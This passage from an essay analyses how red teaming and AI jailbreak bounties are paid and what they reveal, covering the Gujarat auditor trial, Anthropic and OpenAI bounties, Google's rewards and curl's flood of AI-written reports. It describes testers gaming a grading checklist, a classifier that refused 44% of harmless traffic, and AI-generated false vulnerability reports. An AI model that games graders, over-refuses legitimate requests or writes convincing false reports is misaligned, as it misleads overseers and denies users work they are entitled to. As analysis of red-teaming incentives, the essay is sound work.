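The Chinese interviews give some direct evidence. Ren and colleagues report that on one government project, six junior red teamers faced a "blue team" of seventeen senior engineers defending the system. Another organisation's red team consisted of four part-time interns. An outsourced tester said the company left staff to look after their own mental health. At an e-commerce company, managers gradually moved women onto testing pornographic material, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit. If so, the managers were dealing with unpleasant work by choosing people who would put up with it rather than paying more.

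Seventeen interviews are too few to show how typical any of this is, and only two of the interviewees worked for outsourcing firms. But job insecurity matters for the quality of the results, because testers who could easily lose their next contract have more to fear from annoying a client than a professor who spends ten hours a year on red teaming does.

### Do testers soften their reports?

Both outsourced testers in the study described pressure to go easy. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that his team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. The other told Ren and colleagues that managers "want the blue team to win." His team had found that it could interrupt the main functions of a weather prediction system. He said managers were pleased with some early results, which they thought they could use for publicity, but later became furious and ordered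 the team to stop.

At most organisations in the study, red teaming began only after developers had built the product, so a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delayed release. This gives people a motive to discourage serious findings, whether the testers are contractors or employees. An in-house tester at a fashion app described a running joke that the red team and the product director were always on opposing sides. Outsourced testers may be easier to silence, but the study does not compare the two groups' reports, and neither outsourced tester says the final report was false.

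Much better evidence comes from another industry. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

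The ordinary system worked very badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently skipped some measurements. To check the reports, the researchers sent independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for soot and dust fell just below the limit. Across all the pollutants measured, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying with the law.

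About half of the trial's 473 plants, chosen at random, got a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central pool. Each audit earned a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

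By the end of the second year, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common under the new system than under the old one. The change doesn't seem to have come from using more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. But some false reporting continued. For soot and dust, 39% of audit readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-check readings.

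The trial tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't separate the effect of each one. The timing suggests that the bonuses may have had an effect. Auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before any bonus existed. Their readings then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or take a bribe, and still write a false report. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, an honest auditor would lose money.

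### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

A red teamer who works for a fixed fee is in a similar position to the Gujarat auditors. The client chooses the red teamer, pays the bill and can't easily see how much work went into the report. So a higher fee would probably not make red teamers more thorough without some way of checking their work.

Checking is harder in red teaming than for pollution, where a second person can measure the level. A second tester can try to reproduce a reported failure, but has to search again if the first tester reported none. If the first tester reports no easy failures after a week and the second finds one in two hours, the first probably did very little. But searches for severe failures rarely succeed, so a second tester will usually find nothing, whether or not the first one tried. Re-checks could therefore catch testers who skipped the easy work, but would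 rarely catch one who gave up on a difficult search on the first afternoon.

Bonuses for accuracy have a related weakness. A developer could pay more to testers whose findings a colleague can reproduce, but a model may give different answers to the same prompt, so testers would have a reason to hold back failures that happen only occasionally. Some of those failures may be severe.

The client's motives also differ. A plant in Gujarat wanted a clean report because the regulator could fine it or cut off its electricity. A developer that hires red teamers before a release can benefit from learning about failures, since it can fix them before customers or attackers find them, and it may never have to show anyone the report. The GPT-4 testers seem to have had such a client. Most of the OpenAI testers Sherwood News interviewed said that the company listened to them and made changes. The comparison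 with Gujarat is closer when a regulator or the public will rely on the report to judge whether a model is safe. The Chinese interviews suggest that it is also closer when the manager who receives the report has a release date to meet.

### Evaluators who take developers' money, and those who don't

Organisations that assess models independently face this conflict most directly, because their reports are partly meant for outsiders. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models. Some accept and others decline, "depending on their organizational philosophy", but OpenAI does not name those that decline. It says no payment depends on the results.

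That last rule stops a client from paying more for a favourable report. But a plant in Gujarat could get a lenient auditor without paying by result, because it could hire a different one the next year. A developer that chooses its own assessors can do the same. The Gujarat solution took both the choice and the payment of auditors away from the client, whereas OpenAI's rule leaves both with the developer.

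Haize Labs sells red teaming to AI developers. OpenAI paid it to test GPT-4o, and Anthropic was also a customer. Haize Labs' chief executive, Leonard Tang, told Sherwood News that the AI industry needed an outside tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". Having two rival companies as customers makes a tester less dependent on either of them, and a tester known for missing flaws would struggle to find customers. But both customers are developers with models to release, and neither has to hire the firm again.

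An assessor that turns down payment has one less reason to be lenient, but it still needs access to the model and permission to publish. Under contract terms that OpenAI has made public, assessors must get the company's written approval before publishing their research. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, and several assessors have published reports after such a review. Still, even an unpaid assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with the company if it wants early access to the next model.

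## What does paying per finding produce?

A developer that offers a bounty pays only for failures it can reproduce, so it doesn't have to judge how hard a tester worked. Software companies have bought security reports this way for years. A bug bounty gives outsiders a legal way to report a flaw and be paid for it, so they have less reason to publish it or sell it to someone else.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, proposed extending bug bounties to bias and safety problems in AI systems. They argued that people outside an AI company had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. A software company can usually repair a bug, while an AI developer may have no ready fix, but they thought some reports would still be worth paying for because users benefit from knowing about the flaw. They also warned that badly specified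 bounties could create perverse incentives, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide much assurance.

OpenAI's first bug bounty paid $200 to $6,500 per flaw, but only for conventional security flaws, according to TechTarget. Getting ChatGPT to tell people "how to do bad things" was out of scope, and OpenAI asked people to report that through a separate form. Anthropic was running a small invitation-only bounty for safety problems by 2024, and that August it took applications for a larger one aimed at universal jailbreaks.

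### The life of a report

A report's chance of being paid depends first on the program's scope, which a sensible tester reads before starting work. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways to evade account bans, among other things. Findings outside the scope usually earn nothing, so the scope probably affects what testers look for more than the size of the rewards does.

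The tester then submits a report, often through a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs bounty programmes for others. Programmes differ in what the report must contain. OpenAI requires a severe, consistently reproducible problem and a recommended fix for its top reward of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Requiring a fix favours testers who understand how the product works over those who are only good at breaking it.

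Next the developer tries to reproduce the failure, which may not happen every time. OpenAI requires an agent hijacking to work at least 50% of the time. This rule excludes flukes, but also some serious failures. If 1,000 people's agents read malicious text that works one time in ten, it will hijack about 100 of them, but the tester who found the attack earns nothing.

Whether an attack appears to meet the 50% threshold also depends on how many times someone runs it. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed in at least five of ten runs about 37% of the time. A tester who runs three batches of ten and reports the best one has about a 75% chance of appearing to meet the threshold. With 100 runs, the chance that the same attack reaches 50% by luck falls to about 3%. The developer therefore has to repeat the attack many times itself or trust the tester's count.

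If the failure is real, the developer rates its severity. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

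A jailbreak's severity on this scale can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak rates zero.

If a developer used the fourth score to set pay, it would reward testers for easy findings. The score measures how easy a technique is to come across, so one that is already public gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets none. That is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first. Anthropic proposes the scale as a common language for developers and governments, and doesn't tie it to pay.

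A developer that checks for duplicates and pays only for new failures pays nothing for a report of a technique that is already circulating, even though it may need to know about that technique most urgently. Perhaps for this reason, Anthropic (2025) began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public sites, at least where they concerned biological threats.

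Finally, the developer decides what to pay. OpenAI can decide whether to pay and how much, so a tester can't calculate the expected reward even for a failure that is clearly in scope.

### Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty

In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, along with access to safeguards it had not yet released. The safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had to find one technique that would get a Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons.

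No tester got all ten questions answered, but Anthropic scaled rewards by the number answered and paid out $95,000 in total. Almost $3,000 of that was for surveys, at $50 per response, so testers earned about $92,000 for partial successes. Anthropic's public summary mentions only the reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which could give readers the impression that the testers earned nothing.

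Sharma and colleagues used testers' survey reports of their hours, along with usage logs, to estimate that they worked 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that range. On the central estimate, the average active tester worked 26 hours and earned about $500 for findings, or $19.50 an hour. Across the whole range, average hourly earnings are between $12 and $28.

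Many of the best-scoring reports succeeded by exploiting the grading checklist. An AI model used this list of important details to compare each answer with those of a model that had no safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's did. Testers could submit once, learn which of their answers had passed, and try again. Some reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others gained points by getting very long answers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that testers had attacked the grading, the weakest part of the system, rather than the safeguards.

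This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when pay depends on an imperfect measure. It also makes the results harder to interpret. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but none contained more than five answers that matched the unguarded model's detail. The testers had little reason to aim for the higher standard, since an answer with half the detail earned the full amount. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

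One report did seem at first to have answered everything, but a software mistake had let the model continue briefly after the classifier flagged its answer. The classifiers had worked, though that wouldn't have mattered to an attacker. Anthropic had designed its bounty to test classifiers, and this report revealed a fault in how it had installed them.

### What $15 an hour hides

In February 2025 Anthropic put a newer version of the safeguards online for a week and invited anyone to break it. The challenge had eight questions, and participants had to pass each one before moving to the next. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, or about $14.86 per hour of all participants' time.

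That is about what Anthropic's crowdworkers could earn on Mechanical Turk three years earlier, and they knew they would be paid. It is far below the $100 an hour that most of the GPT-4 testers reported. At $100 an hour, 3,700 hours would have cost Anthropic $370,000.

But almost no one in the challenge earned close to $15 an hour. The winning teams got an average of $13,750 each. Someone who won that amount alone and worked 100 hours that week would have made about $137 an hour. The other roughly 335 participants made nothing, so the typical hourly pay was zero.

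The average also includes $25,000 that Anthropic had not promised anyone. When the challenge opened on 3 February, there was no prize. Two days later, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different teams won the two prizes. Two more teams had passed every level without qualifying for either prize, and Anthropic later decided to pay them the additional $25,000. The announced prizes alone would have averaged $8.11 an hour.

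The number of hours may also be too low, because Anthropic's chart of the results shows all 339 people passing the first level. If the count leaves out people who tried that level and failed, real pay per hour was even lower. But people who joined in the first two days were evidently willing to work for nothing, and some of them probably wanted the challenge or the recognition (Anthropic published the winners' names) more than the money.

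For the company, the useful figure is how many hours of work each finding takes. Anthropic got one full pass for every 925 hours participants spent, close to the 800 hours per severe finding in the hypothetical worked example. Only one of the four full passes clearly used a universal jailbreak. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours of collective effort, the prize would have to be about $370,000 to match $100 an hour, more than eighteen times what Anthropic offered. A single success is a very rough guide to the odds, but the gap is large enough that most participants must have been working for something besides the expected prize, or overestimating their chances.

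### Later terms

In May 2025, Anthropic raised its maximum reward to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released. This programme was again invitation-only. It closed after a few days, and its participants moved to a new one covering Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes several of these campaigns, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000.

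Anthropic designed its newest terms, as of January 2026, to correct problems with the old ones. It paid more than before for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered only some of the eight target questions. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. One such answer adds $500 to a $10,000 award, enough to pay for ten hours of further work by a tester who values their time at $50 an hour. Anthropic also began giving testers sample questions and the checklists used to grade them, which Cunningham and colleagues say improved the quality of submissions, and replaced four of the eight target questions.

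It also changed how testers got access. Earlier participants received credits for using Claude, and some may have used them for ordinary work. When counting attempts, Cunningham and colleagues leave out anyone whose messages the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, because such people might not have been red teaming. The newer programme gave access through a special version of the model that used no credits, partly to prevent testers from using credits for other work.

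The time spent on a successful attack varied widely in these campaigns. Against one older set of safeguards, four testers found attacks that got every question answered, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours. Against a stronger set, the only such attack took 100 hours. A reward of $25,000 would come to about $926 an hour in the first case and $250 in the second, not counting the time of testers who failed. We can't tell from these results whether the new rewards worked better than the old, because Anthropic changed the safeguards, the questions and the pay at the same time.

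### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI has run a similar bounty since July 2025, when *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people to attack the safeguards on ChatGPT agent. The test was ten questions about biology and chemistry. The first person to get answers to all ten with a single prompt would win $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer for GPT‑5 that September and added the condition that the attack not set off OpenAI's moderation system.

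In April 2026 OpenAI cut the test to five questions, all on biology, kept the reward at $25,000 and dropped the $10,000 prize. In July it raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, covering GPT-5.6 and later models. Unlike the earlier announcements, the July one doesn't say that only the first finder will be paid.

Halving the number of questions could matter as much as doubling the payment. If an attack gets a satisfactory answer to any given question 80% of the time, its chance of getting satisfactory answers to every question in one run is 11% with ten questions and 33% with five. The new questions may be harder, though.

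OpenAI has not named a winner in its announcements, and there seems to be no public report of one. Someone may still have won, because accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement and a winner might not be free to mention it. In the 2025 and April 2026 programmes, the agreement covered all prompts, findings and communications. It also prevents testers from receiving public credit, which is a large part of the reward for some of them.

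The programmes also differ in how they treat partial success:

| Programme | Top reward | What earns it | What a lesser result earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 2024 | $15,000 | One technique that answers ten questions | A reward scaled by questions answered |
| Anthropic public challenge, February 2025 | $20,000 | First to pass eight levels with a universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight by any method |
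| Anthropic, terms as of January 2026 | $35,000 | One technique that answers eight questions in detail | Less than before for narrower attacks |
| OpenAI biology, 2025 | $25,000 | First to clear ten questions with one prompt | $10,000 for the first team to use several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI biology, April 2026 | $25,000 | First to clear five questions with one prompt | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
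| OpenAI biology, July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | $7,500 | A severe, consistently reproducible problem with a suggested fix | An amount at OpenAI's discretion |

A tester who could answer six questions could be paid under Anthropic's first terms. Under OpenAI's, the same tester must either hope for a discretionary award or spend more unpaid time on the remaining questions, and someone else may finish first.

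Some questions are much easier than others. In Anthropic's first programme, over 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question and only four got one to the hardest. If a scaled reward adds the same amount for every question, testers will answer the easy ones and leave the hard ones alone. Paying a large sum for a complete set makes the hardest question the one worth working on, since testers can't get the money without it.

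### What nobody is paid to look for

Developers have good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone without scientific training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. If they needed ten answers and had a 60% chance of getting each, their chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. A technique that works every time removes that obstacle. Requiring a universal jailbreak also spares the developer from triaging thousands of trivial reports, since getting the model to say something rude doesn't qualify.

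But an expert may need only one answer. A jailbreak that works only on the question that has held up a skilled person's project for months could be more dangerous than one that gives a beginner an overview of everything. Under a rule that pays only for universal jailbreaks, a tester who finds the narrow one has no financial reason to report it. An unreliable technique could also fail to meet OpenAI's 50% rule. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a rating when a particular output is serious enough, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

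A patient attacker can also combine techniques, so five narrow jailbreaks that each cover two questions are as useful to them as a universal one. OpenAI's $10,000 prize for clearing the questions with several prompts gave testers a reason to look for such combinations, but the April 2026 terms left rewards for them to OpenAI's discretion.

These bounties don't cover most other kinds of failure. One of the GPT-4 testers noticed fabrications in Farsi, which wouldn't qualify because they involved no attacker and no forbidden question. A universal-jailbreak bounty also wouldn't pay anyone to check whether the safeguards block too many harmless requests. That was the main fault of the first system Anthropic tested, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

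OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty fills some of the gap, since it pays for hijacked agents and other harmful actions by OpenAI's products. It excludes jailbreaks, which is understandable because a public programme that accepted them would get an enormous number of easy findings. OpenAI instead runs private campaigns for particular harms, and it may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. A tester who finds a severe jailbreak in an area with no current campaign is in a weak position, because the problem may have no clear remedy. Brundage and colleagues thought a report could still be worth buying in that situation.

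Larger rewards also draw people with transferable skills towards conventional security. OpenAI paid at most $7,500 for a safety report when that programme launched, while its separate security bounty now pays up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### What an unclaimed bounty proves

An unclaimed bounty, like a tester's report of no failures, is stronger evidence when people have searched for longer. If successes arrive at random but at a steady average rate, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would suggest, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes an average of at least 1,600 hours of this kind of searching.

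The February 2025 challenge shows how wrong that calculation can be. For the first five of its seven days, nobody passed all eight levels, so nobody had earned a prize. If participants spread their hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,600 hours by then, and the same formula would have estimated an average of at least 900 hours per full pass. Four teams then succeeded in the last two days, or about one for every 260 hours. Successes don't come at a steady rate, because people learn from their failed attempts and build on partial results.

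The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't investigate people who kept triggering them. An unclaimed bounty can understate the danger, but because of these differences, a claimed one can also exaggerate it.

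A bounty's results depend on who takes part as well as how long they spend. Bounty hunters spent many hours on one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues describe, sending 569,000 messages, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer every question. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports this in a footnote, but it is probably the best direct evidence on what an unclaimed bounty proves. The bounty showed only that its own participants couldn't break the system on the terms offered.

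OpenAI's experience is similar. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the company's safeguards outside any bounty. It gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and a set of universal jailbreaks against its monitoring systems, found by hand and with automated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the company used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI later said it had used jailbreaks found this way to strengthen the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. As a developer finds and fixes more jailbreaks itself, the remaining ones become harder for bounty hunters to find, so a fixed reward is less worth pursuing.

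An unclaimed bounty is also evidence about only one version of a system. Anthropic's first programme tested a prototype that was too restrictive to release. OpenAI's April 2026 bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of its coding tool, Codex, and the company stopped accepting attacks on that model in July.

The size of the reward also limits which attackers we can draw conclusions about. If a $50,000 bounty goes unclaimed, the invited testers may not have expected to succeed with $50,000 worth of effort. A government or a well-funded criminal group might spend far more, and wouldn't need an invitation.

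A developer can make the result more informative by publishing how many people took part, how long they worked and how close they came. Anthropic has done this, while OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounty include no such figures. Partial results are especially useful. Against the newest safeguards that Cunningham and colleagues tested, bounty hunters spent about 1,736 hours without getting the model to answer all eight questions, but one of them needed only 30 hours to find an attack that got it to answer more than five.

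## Do larger rewards bring more severe findings or only more reports?

When OpenAI and Anthropic raised their bounties, they also changed the rules or the systems under attack, so it is hard to say what effect the larger rewards had. Google's bounty for ordinary software flaws offers a cleaner test. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main programme, which had barely changed since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while the reward for running an attacker's code on one of Google's least important applications stayed at $1,337 to $5,000.

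Wang and colleagues, who all held posts at Google Research, used the company's internal records to count bugs per month from January 2023 to December 2024, covering 18 months under the old rewards and six under the new. The data cover 957 bugs from 487 people. For comparison, they used another 367 bugs from two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. The main analysis stops at the end of 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and bug hunters took up AI tools, either of which could have changed the numbers.

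A "bug" in this study is a distinct vulnerability that Google's engineers had checked and accepted. The figures therefore leave out the invalid reports that the engineers also had to read.

### What Google got for its money

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) | Estimated jump in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | 10.1 a month, not significant |
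| High severity or above | 9.88 | 15.33 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) | 6.3 a month, not significant |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) | 4.0 a month, just short of significant |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) | 2.3 a month, significant |

Elasticity is the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. Google's reviewers mark a bug as high merit when the report is of exceptional quality. The number of these bugs rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month (211%), while the average payment for one rose from $5,064 to $13,017 (157%). That is an elasticity of 1.34, so their number grew proportionally more than the reward. The elasticity for bugs of high severity or above was only 0.24. At that rate, doubling the reward would produce roughly a quarter more of these bugs.

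The intervals are wide because the most valuable bugs are rare. The monthly averages imply about 27 high-merit bugs in the 18 months before the change and 28 in the six months after. At the bottom of the interval, an elasticity of 0.36, doubling the reward would bring 36% more of these bugs. At the top, it would bring more than six times as many. The top-tier figure is even less certain, since the published shares imply only about six such bugs before the change and 20 after. The direction of the effect is clear, but an elasticity of 7.24 is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

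Bug counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to pay. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before the reward increase and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the two lines at July 2024. The gap for all bugs together was 10.1 a month, but the interval ran from 8 fewer bugs to 28 more, so the rewards may have had no effect on the total. When they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the programme, the total didn't rise, but the number of top-tier and high-merit bugs still did.

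Only the top tier showed a statistically significant gap, which is the study's best evidence that the money caused the change. The comparison programmes had no significant change in any type of bug. However, the method could miss a real effect on other types, because difficult bugs can take months to find and the effect would then appear as a gradual rise.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of the cost. Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 for 35 bugs to about $202,000 for 48. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each extra bug cost about $11,500, and each extra bug of high severity or above cost about $17,000. That is more than the average payment of $7,558 for such a bug because Google also paid the new rate for the ten a month that it used to get at the old one. This may be good value for a company whose products hold billions of people's data, but a developer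 with a smaller budget might do better to spend the money on hourly testers.

### Why the measures of value disagree

The three measures of value in the table describe different things. Tier depends on which product the bug is in, and the top tier covers products where a flaw could have global impact. Severity describes what an attacker could do with the flaw. Merit is mostly about the report.

Hunters have much more control over which tier of product they work on than over the severity of the flaws they find. The new rewards rose most for the top tier, and hunters seem to have shifted to those products in response. Some of the jump may also come from the new reward table, which redrew the boundaries between tiers when it raised rewards.

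The number of high-merit bugs may have increased partly because people wrote better reports about bugs they would have found anyway. Google adjusts payments for report quality, so when the basic reward triples, an extra day spent on the write-up earns more. But Wang and colleagues note that high merit often indicates novelty as well, and better reports are still useful because engineers can act on them faster.

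The share of critical and high-severity bugs, however, stayed about the same, within the margin of error. Only the share of low-severity bugs clearly grew, from about 2% to about 5%. The low elasticity slightly understates the change because it measures growth relative to a larger starting number. Google received 5.45 more bugs of high severity or above each month, compared with 3 more in the top tier.

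Easy findings did not go away either. Bugs in ordinary Google applications, two tiers below the top, fell from about 29% of the total to about 14%, but the share from the lowest tier did not fall. Apparently, people left the mid-tier targets for the best-paid ones, while those who had been reporting flaws in unimportant products kept doing so. The worked example assumes that every tester follows the best expected pay, but many of Google's bug hunters don't.

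### Who responded

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had reported something to the programme before July 2024, from newcomers. Veterans found a larger share of the top-tier and high-merit bugs than they had in earlier periods, which suggests that they could have found such bugs before but hadn't thought the old rewards worth the effort.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but some of them were unusually good and found more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. The improvement covers a group of people, so one star performer can't explain it. Few of the group had moved from Google's other programmes. The higher rewards may have attracted more skilled people or led equally skilled people to work harder.

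The paper suggests that there are two kinds of bug hunter. Professionals treat the work as a major source of income and notice when the rewards change. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while using a product and report it if the payment makes writing it up worthwhile, so tripling the payment makes little difference to them. Most participants are incidental hunters, which would explain why the change in rewards affected what people found but not how many people joined.

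Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounties. Google would then have gained what its rivals lost, and software in general would be no safer. This could matter more for AI developers, who compete for a smaller pool of skilled testers. An invitation-only bounty may also benefit less from raising rewards, because talented newcomers who hear about the increase can't take part without an invitation.

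The increase may not last. Top-tier and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the more accessible ones. High-merit bugs also increased in the comparison programmes in 2025, mostly in AI products that Google had newly opened to hunters. Giving hunters new products to attack can evidently bring in good findings too.

### Are bug hunters insensitive to price?

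*Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) studied bounties at many companies, using data from the bounty platform HackerOne. Sridhar's Stanford thesis of the same title estimates that the elasticity of reports with respect to reward is between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median. A 10% larger reward would then bring only 1% to 2% more reports, so hunters would be largely insensitive to price.

A simple comparison between companies could produce that result by accident. A company that struggles to attract reports might raise its rewards for that reason, which would make high rewards look useless. To address this, the thesis uses instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to isolate differences in reward that are unrelated to how many reports a company would otherwise receive.

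This result is almost the same as the comparable figure in the Google study. Google's elasticity for all bugs was 0.21, with an interval that includes most of the range in the thesis. Google saw large responses only for top-tier and high-merit bugs, which were too few to have much effect on the total. Similarly, a strong response from a few professionals looking for the most valuable flaws could easily fail to show up in a median across many hunters and companies.

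So the two studies are compatible, and both suggest that a developer can't get many more findings by raising every reward. The thesis also finds that new programmes reduce the number of reports to existing ones, which is consistent with Google having drawn some of its best newcomers from other programmes.

Both studies describe a time when writing a convincing report took a person some work. That was no longer true by 2026.

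### When a report costs almost nothing to write

Suppose someone can use an AI tool to write a plausible report in five minutes, and a company accepts 1% of such reports and pays $500 for each one it accepts. These numbers are invented, but not extreme. The sender would earn an average of $5 per report, or $60 an hour, so submitting worthless reports could pay a decent wage.

If an engineer needs an hour to check each report, the company spends 100 hours checking reports for every finding it accepts. At $100 an hour, that is $10,000 for triage, on top of the $500 reward. Raising the reward to $1,000 would increase the checking to 200 hours per accepted finding, because people could then earn the same $60 an hour from reports that are right only one time in 200. Before AI tools, the time it took to write a report kept most of these people away.

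The curl project has published the most detailed record of how a bounty worked in practice. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. The project ran a bounty from April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, considered this a success. In most years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025, as Stenberg recounts in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the figure fell below 5%.

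Many of the bad reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, text that described a flaw convincingly but wrongly. Others came from people who twisted whatever they had found into a critical vulnerability and argued at length when the team disagreed. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after the first few reports nobody would admit to using it. He also tried bans, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree.

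People suggested charging a small fee for each report. In the invented example, a $5 fee would wipe out the expected profit from a report with a 1% chance of earning $500, but would hardly matter to someone with a 50% chance. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because some people with real findings would not pay.

Curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. Reports soon fell substantially, though curl had also moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, a code-hosting site, and some senders may not have followed. In March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the reports returned. *High-Quality Chaos*, which Stenberg wrote in April 2026, puts the volume at about double the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, about three times the 2025 share. Together, these figures imply that curl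 was receiving reports of real vulnerabilities at about six times the 2025 rate, when it still paid rewards.

The improvement in quality should be credited to better AI tools rather than to the end of the bounty. Nearly all the new reports showed signs of AI use, and people from many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. The bounty may not fully explain the earlier slop either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for bugs, such as Ruby and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed mostly flat. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the problem. But curl's experience shows that, once the tools were good enough, many people would look for flaws without being paid.

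In *The pressure*, a later post, Stenberg writes that every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years was of low or medium severity, and that the project last published a high-severity one in October 2023. Curl kept paying for bugs for more than two years after that, so severe findings were absent even while the bounty was running. Perhaps few severe bugs are left after almost 30 years of careful work on the program.

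Even good reports take time to handle. By then curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. For each, the team had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw had first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on this, and his wife had said for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

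### What Google and GitHub changed

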